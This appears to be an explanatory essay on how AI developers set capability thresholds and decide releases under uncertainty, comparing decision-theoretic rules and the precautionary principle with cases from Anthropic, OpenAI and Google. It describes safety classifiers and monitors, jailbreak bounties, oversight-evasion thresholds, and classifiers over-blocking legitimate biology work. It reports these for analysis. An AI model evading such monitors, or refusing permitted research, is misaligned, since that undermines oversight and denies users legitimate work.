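The objection to such limits is that a high score, such as o3's in virology, does not show whether a model would help an attacker. A harmless model may exceed the limit, and a capable one may score below it because the testers prompted it badly.

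Yet outsiders can check a numerical threshold, so critics could show that Grok 4 had passed the draft's limits. Nobody could have shown that it helped "significantly", although that wording better describes the concern.

Meta uses scores more defensibly, to decide when to test further. It gives a model simple hacking puzzles and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once is 75 percent or more in any category, Meta moves on to realistic tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines. A model that solves a puzzle on about one attempt in eight would reach that threshold. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower" without running the realistic tests, so a capable model would skip them if poor elicitation kept its scores low.

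Meta's limits on refusals are easier to criticise. In Meta's example, a model must refuse or safely answer one set of questions relevant to biological weapons at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent under typical attacks on its safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker who got through 60 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three tries about 94 percent of the time. The limit is precise, but it is hard to see how Meta could conclude from it that a determined person is unlikely to get help.

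### The December 2025 assessment

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with standard practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, rating each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency.

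The median company scored 18 percent overall, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. On risk analysis, the part that deals with thresholds, the median was 17 percent and the highest score was OpenAI's 28 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Companies can copy governance from older industries, but much of what good risk analysis for AI would require does not yet exist.

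Several things were missing from every framework or nearly every one:

- No company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would accept. xAI came closest to a figure, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but gave no probability.
- Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds.
- None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.
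- Ten did little or nothing to track changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.
- None showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

The scores are an imperfect guide because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a company could score well for having a threshold even if it was badly placed. Some criteria also require probabilities of the kind that Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable to base decisions on, so low scores on those criteria partly reflect the state of the science. But a company can explain how it chose a threshold, or promise to monitor what attackers can do, without estimating a probability.

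The assessment also covers versions that several companies have since replaced. Those versions predate, for example, Meta's refusal figures and Google's rules for accepting the risk of a model that might evade oversight. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, before the rewrite.

### Hard cases

Two nearly identical models can face very different requirements if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the worked example, a model that raises novices' success rate to 14 percent adds a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 a year and needs no safeguards. One that raises it to 16 percent adds 1.1 in 10,000, but safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would cut this to 0.11. The less capable model would then be about eight times as dangerous. Google considers a model acceptable for release if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities needed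 to contribute substantially to the risk.

Developers deal with this by leaving a safety margin, so that they act below the level they believe is dangerous. Google's alert thresholds include such a margin, and in April 2026 the company also added lower "tracked" levels, with proportionate safeguards, for harm that would be significant but not severe. It is difficult to decide how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, so that a test would give warning before models had grown much further. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

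A model can also be very strong in an ability that no threshold covers. An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, with a "critical" level for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, also includes harmful manipulation in its risk tiers. An exceptionally persuasive model could therefore come under that framework even though the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls its foundation, no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

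Companies have different reasons for not setting thresholds for some capabilities. Meta includes only disasters that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it leaves slower harms to other policies. Cohere excluded the risk of AI systems that replicate themselves because it considered research on its likelihood too immature. It thus treated an unknown probability as a reason to set no threshold, which is the reverse of Meta's rule for its "critical" rating. Stelling and colleagues scored every company at 10 percent or less on its search for new kinds of risk, so a developer is unlikely to have already set a threshold for a capability that surprises it.

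The last difficulty is that companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them as models come close. xAI's limits disappeared a month after a model passed them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its model Astra neared the critical level for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

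These revisions do not all change the thresholds in the same direction. OpenAI still applied the existing threshold to Astra, and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met it. A developer ought to correct its thresholds when it learns more about how an attack would work. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with most new versions, so readers can see every change of wording, but not how much more risk the new wording allows.

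A stated risk limit would help with that. If the developer in the worked example raised its threshold from 15 percent to 30 percent, the added risk at the threshold would rise from 1 in 10,000 a year to 2.5 in 10,000. The developer would have to argue that it had overestimated the number of serious attempts, or their chance of success, by a factor of 2.5, or admit that it was now willing to accept 2.5 times the risk.

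## Decision rules that need no probability

A developer who derives a capability threshold from a risk limit has to guess how often people will attempt an attack and how often those attempts will succeed. Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing without such guesses. Some use only the payoff of each option in each situation. Others also use a range for the probability, or a list of possible futures.

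One release decision, with invented payoffs, is enough to compare these rules. A developer can release a finished model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. The model is either harmless or dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would end in disaster. A release is worth 1 to society, and the disaster causes a loss of 100. Safeguards prevent nine tenths of that loss, but they also reduce the benefit by a tenth because they get in the way of some legitimate users.

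| Option | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1 | −99 | −99 | 99 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.9 | −9.1 | −9.1 | 9.1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the developer knew the probability *p* that the model is dangerous, it could compare the expected payoffs of the three options, which are 1 − 100*p*, 0.9 − 10*p* and 0.

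### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the developer looks at the worst that could happen under each option and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of option *a* in situation *s*, the rule is:

choose the *a* with the highest value of min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)

The worst payoffs are −99, −9.1 and 0, so under maximin the developer holds the model back. The rule requires no probabilities, only the order of the payoffs from best to worst. This is also its weakness, because the developer would hold back even if a harmless release were worth a million. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it.

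The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer something hardly acceptable under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary rule on these conditions and added that the threat has to be realistic. He imagines a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who knew nothing about the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

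An AI developer may well lack reliable probabilities and face an unacceptable worst case, but it is harder to argue that people care little about the benefits they lose when a model is withheld, for instance in medicine. Sunstein makes this objection to Gardiner. People hardly need a rule telling them to be cautious when they give up almost nothing by doing so, and in most real disputes they would give up a good deal.

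Economists have also objected that following maximin means being infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection where nobody can assign any probability, but accepts that it has some force where people know the probability is small. Suppose the developer knew that *p* was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. Even at 0.05 percent, releasing the model without safeguards would have an expected payoff of 0.95, but under maximin the developer would still hold it back.

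Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. The regret of an option is how far its payoff falls short of the best available in the same situation:

regret(*a*, *s*) = (best payoff available in *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Holding back a harmless model gives a regret of 1, while releasing a dangerous one with safeguards gives a regret of 9.1, so the developer holds back under this rule too. It would switch to releasing with safeguards if they prevented more than 98.1 percent of the loss, compared with 99.1 percent under maximin.

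Maximin and minimax regret can conflict more sharply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Treating the lake could lead to both losses, a total of −17, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. But doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than treating the lake, while treating it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, so the minimax regret choice is to treat it. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits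 that people forgo.

### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the developer calculates how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. It sets the expected payoffs of two options equal and solves for *p*:

1 − 100*p* = 0.9 − 10*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0011

0.9 − 10*p* = 0, which gives *p* = 0.09

Releasing without safeguards is best if *p* is below about 0.11 percent, releasing with safeguards is best between that and 9 percent, and holding back is best above 9 percent. The developer needs to know only which range contains *p*, and people whose estimates differ widely may still agree on that.

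Sunstein recommends the method to regulators under what he calls bounded uncertainty, where they know the limits of a quantity but nothing about how likely the values in between are. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method cannot help them.

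Break-even points are also only as reliable as the payoff estimates. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they would fall to about 0.011 percent and 0.9 percent. A developer that cannot say whether an attack would kill ten people or a million therefore cannot calculate its break-even points reliably.

### Maxmin expected utility

A developer with no idea of *p* could apply the principle of insufficient reason, which treats every situation as equally likely. Sunstein calls this principle essentially arbitrary, and the answer does depend on how someone counts the situations. A developer that counted two, one harmless and one dangerous, would put *p* at 50 percent and hold back. A developer that distinguished eleven ways for the model to be harmless and one way for it to be dangerous would put *p* at 8 percent and release with safeguards.

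The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), allowed the chooser to have a whole set of probabilities instead of one. Call the set *C*. For each option, the chooser calculates the expected payoff under every probability in *C*, keeps the lowest, and then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

choose the *a* with the highest value of min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)]

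| Assumed range for *p* | Lowest expected payoff: no safeguards | With safeguards | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0 | Release without safeguards |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | −4 | 0.4 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| 0.001 to 0.2 | −19 | −1.1 | 0 | Hold back |
| 0 to 1 | −99 | −9.1 | 0 | Hold back |

The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single probability, and to maximin when it contains every probability from 0 to 1.

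The rule also explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, where the share of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. The lowest chance of winning is one third for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, so someone who follows the rule bets on red. The lowest chance is two thirds for black-or-yellow and one third for red-or-yellow, so the same person bets on black-or-yellow. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices.

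Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as though following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking options consistently. Two replace a stricter condition in the usual theory. Under the first, someone who is indifferent between two options never thinks a mixture of them worse than either. Under the second, combining both options with the same sure payoff does not reverse the preference between them. (The usual theory requires this for combinations with any third option, sure or not.)

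The proof starts from a person's preferences and works back to the set of probabilities, so it gives no guidance on which set a developer ought to have. This matters a great deal in the release decision. Both kinds of release have a lower expected payoff the higher *p* is, so the lowest expected payoff always comes from the top of the range, and the bottom makes no difference. A developer that assumes *p* is at most 8 percent releases with safeguards, while one that assumes it could be 10 percent holds back, even if they agree about everything else. Because the choice depends on the assumed upper limit, the argument about the missing probability becomes an argument about that limit.

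Evaluations can sometimes provide an upper limit on *p*, because *p* cannot be higher than the probability that the model has the capability. In the earlier testing example, a clean result left that probability at about 9 percent, almost exactly the point at which holding back becomes the better choice. A clean result on the more sensitive test left it at about 1 percent, well inside the range for releasing with safeguards. But both figures depend on the developer's initial estimate of 20 percent. If that estimate had been 50 percent, the limit after a clean result on the weaker test would have been 29 percent.

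*Objective and Subjective Rationality* considers maxmin expected utility alongside a stricter rule, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. If the range is 0.001 to 0.05, releasing with safeguards is better than holding back at every probability. But releasing without safeguards is very slightly better than releasing with them at the bottom of the range and much worse at the top, so the rule does not rank the two kinds of release. If the range extends to 0.2, the rule cannot rank any of the three options against another. A developer often cannot decide by this rule alone, but when it can, it has an argument that should persuade anyone whose own probability falls within the range.

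### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, planners list possible futures and look for options that work tolerably well in most of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should prepare for AI crises this way because the usual ranking of risks by likelihood and impact has served them badly. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

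One way to score an option is to count the futures in which it comes close enough to the best available:

score(*a*) = (number of futures in which the regret of *a* is at most *t*) ÷ (number of futures)

Here *t* is the largest shortfall the developer will tolerate, say 0.5. Each future is a set of assumptions. In the release decision, the developer could combine three values of *p* (0.1, 1 and 10 percent) with three assumptions about how much of the loss the safeguards prevent (99, 90 and 50 percent), then calculate the expected payoffs as before in each of the nine resulting futures.

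Releasing with safeguards is tolerable in eight of the nine futures, releasing without them in four, and holding back in three. The developer therefore releases with safeguards. That choice is intolerable only if *p* is 10 percent and the safeguards prevent just half the loss, which gives the developer a reason to spend its remaining time attacking its own safeguards.

The rule doesn't require anyone to say which future is most likely, but someone has to choose which futures to list. A more worried team might leave out the 0.1 percent value and add 20 and 50 percent. Holding back would be tolerable in eight of its 12 futures and releasing with safeguards in seven, so the team would hold back. As with the upper limit in maxmin expected utility, an unstated view about probability decides the result.

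Mengesha and colleagues accept that a list of scenarios without explicit weights, including their own, is still weighted by what people choose to put on it. They cite a set of 15 American emergency-planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. They respond by declaring their choices in advance. For each of four kinds of AI crisis, such as one involving biology or one in which people lose control of a system, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to cover every combination.

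They then rated what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario, and ranked those needs under five decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions helped in just 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a model already in use came first, at 32 percent. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could start preparing before it had settled how likely each crisis was or how cautious to be. The evidence for this agreement is thin so far, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 measures, each at most twice.

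### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting without a probability comes from environmental policy. The precautionary principle grew out of German policy of the 1970s, and countries have since written versions of it into many international agreements and into European Union law. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, use an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found three parts in every version: a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about what causes it, and a response. The general form is:

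if an activity threatens damage *D*, and knowledge of the link between them meets standard *K*, then make response *R*

People usually divide versions of the precautionary principle into weak and strong ones. Under a weak version, uncertainty is not an acceptable excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat. A strong version requires precautions against a threat despite the uncertainty. The standard weak example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The standard strong example is the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others in Wisconsin.

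| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | "Threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "Threats of harm to human health or the environment", however small |
| Knowledge | "Lack of full scientific certainty" | "Some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" |
| Response | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, after examining every alternative, including no action |
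| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

The Rio wording only rules out using uncertainty as a reason for inaction so, as Turner and Hartzell point out, someone can comply with it while taking no precautions at all. For example, an AI developer would not violate it by releasing a risky model on the grounds that a competitor would soon release a similar one.

The Wingspread wording of the precautionary principle requires more but does not specify how much evidence makes something a threat. Turner and Hartzell argue that no threshold works well, because if a bare possibility is enough, every activity is a threat, and if good evidence is required, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. The wording also does not specify who pays for the precautions or what kind to take. A developer could hold a model back, add safeguards to make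 harm less likely, or prepare to limit the damage afterwards, and each would count as a precautionary measure.

### Who has to prove what

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Wingspread rule on the burden of proof requires the proponent of an activity to show to some standard that it is safe before going ahead. Under the older approach, nobody could stop the activity until its opponents had shown to some standard that it was harmful. Critics have sometimes read the rule as a demand that companies prove their products absolutely safe, which nobody could do, but the encyclopedia considers this a misreading.

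The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is balanced, as it now is with Anthropic's quick biology tests. These results are not enough to justify releasing the model without stronger safeguards if the developer has to show that it is safe, but they are also not enough to block that release if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

Safety frameworks often assign the burden of proof implicitly, through the wording of their thresholds. Google's "cannot rule out" wording for models that might evade oversight puts the burden on the company, while its wording for weapons and hacking puts the burden on whoever suspects the danger.

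Placing the burden of proof on the proponent also gives companies a reason to test their products. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has little reason to look for harm. But AI developers would also have a reason to test weakly, because a model can look safe when testers prompt it badly. They would therefore have to meet a standard for eliciting the model's capabilities or let outsiders do the testing. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden. Opponents would give some evidence that serious or irreversible harm is possible, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity to get it approved.

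### Whether strong versions forbid everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating any risk of harm forbids both of them and everything in between. A developer that releases a model may help an attacker. One that withholds it may delay a treatment or leave the lead to a less careful company, and one that adds safeguards may block a scientist working on vaccines. Nobody can establish how likely any of these harms is.

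Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and assume that nature is safer than technology. These biases may explain why the risk of an AI catastrophe seems to call for precaution while the risk of slowing the search for medicines does not. But even if they explain why people favor precaution, withholding a model could still be the smaller risk.

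Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few versions of it apply to every risk, however small, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), calls the full objection a dilemma, because critics also say that a weak version is too obvious to be useful. The history of asbestos is evidence against that second claim, since for years people used the lack of proof that it caused lung disease as a reason not to regulate it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, reversible steps such as requiring a warning label on products with saccharin. These cases concern the environment and health, and withholding a leading AI model could have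 much larger downsides than requiring a label.

One way out of the dilemma is to restrict the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself supports a version of this in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that people sometimes underestimate the expected cost of a catastrophe and that politicians put off precautions whose benefits come much later. For AI developers, a principle limited to irreversible harm would count most strongly against publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

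The restriction removes the conflict with small risks, but a precaution can also risk catastrophe. Someone who believes that a careful developer's delay would let a reckless one control the technology can use the same principle to forbid the delay. Steel makes the same objection to requiring a minimum amount of evidence, since the evidence for a precaution's harms may meet that requirement too.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two requirements. A version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for, and people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find such a version, they first set a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule does not contradict itself.

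Suppose the developer in the release decision aims never to cause a loss greater than 10. This rules out releasing without safeguards, which could cost 99. Releasing with safeguards (a loss of at most 9.1) and holding back both meet the target, and the safeguards cost less, so the developer releases with them. With a target of 5, it would have to hold back. Now suppose someone suggests that a withheld model might have prevented an epidemic costing 20. If the developer sets a low standard of evidence, a target of 10 rules out holding back as well as releasing without safeguards, and a target of 5 rules out all three options. To get an answer under the stricter target, the developer has to raise the standard until only one of the two threats meets it, which is impossible if the evidence for both is equally poor.

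## Acting as if a threshold had been crossed

In the hypothetical release decision, releasing the model with safeguards was the better choice if the probability of danger was above about 0.11 percent. Testers can rarely show that a probability is below that. For some capabilities, developers have therefore adopted a cruder rule. If they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, they apply the safeguards as though it had.

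Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required the next level of safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

The rule requires people in the company who want ordinary protections for a model to show that these are enough, and an inconclusive result counts against them. If safety staff instead had to prove that a model is dangerous, most models would be released with ordinary protections by default, because that proof usually takes a trial with human participants and there is seldom time for one before launch.

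Acting as if a threshold had been crossed also changes which tests matter. In the system card for its Claude 4 models (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a release), Anthropic separates rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. A poor score on a rule-out evaluation is meant to establish that the model falls below a threshold, while a rule-in evaluation is meant to establish that the model has crossed it and typically involves a human trial. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations. A high score on one of them takes away the company's grounds for saying that the model isn't dangerous, but doesn't prove that it is.

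### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It tested whether either could help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons. In the main human trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent.

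| Test | Result that rules the capability out | Result that rules it in | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | Below 27 of 33 | None stated | 17 | 17 |

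Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. That was reasonable because the groups were small. Each group's average had a margin of 13 points either way, and scores at the ends of those margins would give a ratio between the averages as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

The trial also could not have shown that the model had the capability. The group without Claude scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, short of the fivefold threshold. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. On that reading, the trial could only show that the model was clearly weak or leave the company unsure.

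Other evidence was mixed. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. But every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found mistakes in the model's advice that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. A 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, which Anthropic later described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), had found no benefit from Claude, but the pilot had only eight participants, and those without Claude also did surprisingly well.

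The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after its previous model to apply the stricter safeguards to its next frontier model, whether or not that model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for that stricter set. Its main addition to the product was a group of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons as Claude writes. Anthropic also began paying outsiders to report jailbreaks that work across many questions, and planned to patch them within days to weeks. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights, the company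 used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that copying such large files would take a thief long enough to be noticed.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called the principle a "bias towards caution" and stressed that Anthropic was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky.

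### ChatGPT agent and later OpenAI models

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code to complete tasks for a user. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High anyway.

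OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High and that the new one was somewhat better. Each improvement looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that several together could push a model over the threshold. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could pass any threshold this way without noticing.

The tests did not show a large jump. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, and it scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. It did better on questions whose answers were scattered across obscure publications. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten such questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, and it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts who spent three to five hours each with an unrestricted version thought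 it would especially help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners, the group the threshold concerns, would still need practical skills, and the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on other sensitive biology. It also added two layers of monitoring to all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI bans accounts that seek weapons help and may report extreme cases to the police.

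OpenAI described the reasoning version of GPT-5 in almost identical words that August, and has since applied its High safeguards for biology to later models in that family.

OpenAI had judged its models to be below High in hacking until February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It chose a test for each skill. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests used simulated networks without active defenders and puzzles that left out much of a real campaign. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

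The new model did clearly better on the simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. On the consistency test, which had kept the older model below High, the new model scored 90 percent and the older one 87 percent. If both made three attempts at each of the 34 problems that OpenAI ran, the gap was about three attempts out of 102. The new model solved none of the security company Irregular's own multi-stage scenarios.

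This time the safeguards left most abilities available, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. OpenAI monitored accounts and sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity to keep using them.

### Google's early warnings

Under the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind acts when a model reaches an alert threshold, which means that the model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests.

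In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems. The Decoder reported that Google's review found the model might have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources build weapons of mass destruction. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level, so it is harder to tell what changed in the product than it was with Opus 4. An alert may speed up that work without being the reason for it. After an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, set off an alert for hacking, Google tested more often and brought its safeguards forward. In 2026, Google ran additional tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro after a hacking alert, concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and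 kept the safeguards in place, according to a model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents.

Google tries to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold by running more tests, while Anthropic and OpenAI have left that question open and kept their safeguards in place. Google's approach gives outsiders a clearer answer, provided the further tests can distinguish a model near the critical level from one that has reached it.

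### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company would apply the safeguards itself and then use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors, who might require the same of everyone. In February 2026 it reported that the plan to persuade others had mostly failed. Several models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It gave biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity", because neither the quick tests nor the trial with 153 novices had settled whether the risk was high or low.

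Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. The rule had shifted the burden of proof only within the company. A government asked to impose costs on every developer will want evidence that the danger is real, and a company that acted only because it could not rule the danger out has none to offer. Better evidence might not have been enough, since Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation.

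The uncertainty has lasted through several generations of models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released later in 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones. It justified the level of protection partly by judging that Opus 5 posed no more risk in this area than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.

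In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that the company had seen concerning results in its trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The blocked activity bears on the second unknown on the way to harm, whether anyone will try, but it does not show that the people Anthropic blocked would have succeeded with the model's help.

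### The costs, and the replies

The clearest drawback is for biologists. Anthropic warned from the start that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and Amodei conceded in the same reply that they still do so often enough that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

Better engineering can reduce how often classifiers mistakenly block legitimate requests, but attackers are so rare that it cannot remove the problem. Suppose a million requests about sensitive biology include ten from people planning an attack, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of those ten and only 1 percent of the rest. It would stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Halving the error rate on legitimate requests would still block around 500 of them for each dangerous request stopped. Anthropic's exemptions help some legitimate users,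 but it offers them to organisations it already has a relationship with, so new laboratories and independent researchers are less likely to benefit.

It is also uncertain how much the safeguards achieve. OpenAI reported that training alone made ChatGPT agent respond safely to about 88 percent of the hardest prompts from specialists trying to break it, and it relied on the monitors for the rest. Anthropic's paid testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it fixed. These tests measure how safeguards perform against people hired to attack them. If no biological attack follows, that may be because the safeguards worked, because the models were never much help, or because nobody tried. An attacker could also use another company's model. In late 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared the policies of eight leading developers and found no published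 safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

In the hypothetical release decision, safeguards would never be the best choice if they prevented only a tenth of the loss instead of nine tenths. The developer should then release the model without safeguards if the probability of danger is below 1 percent and hold it back if the probability is higher.

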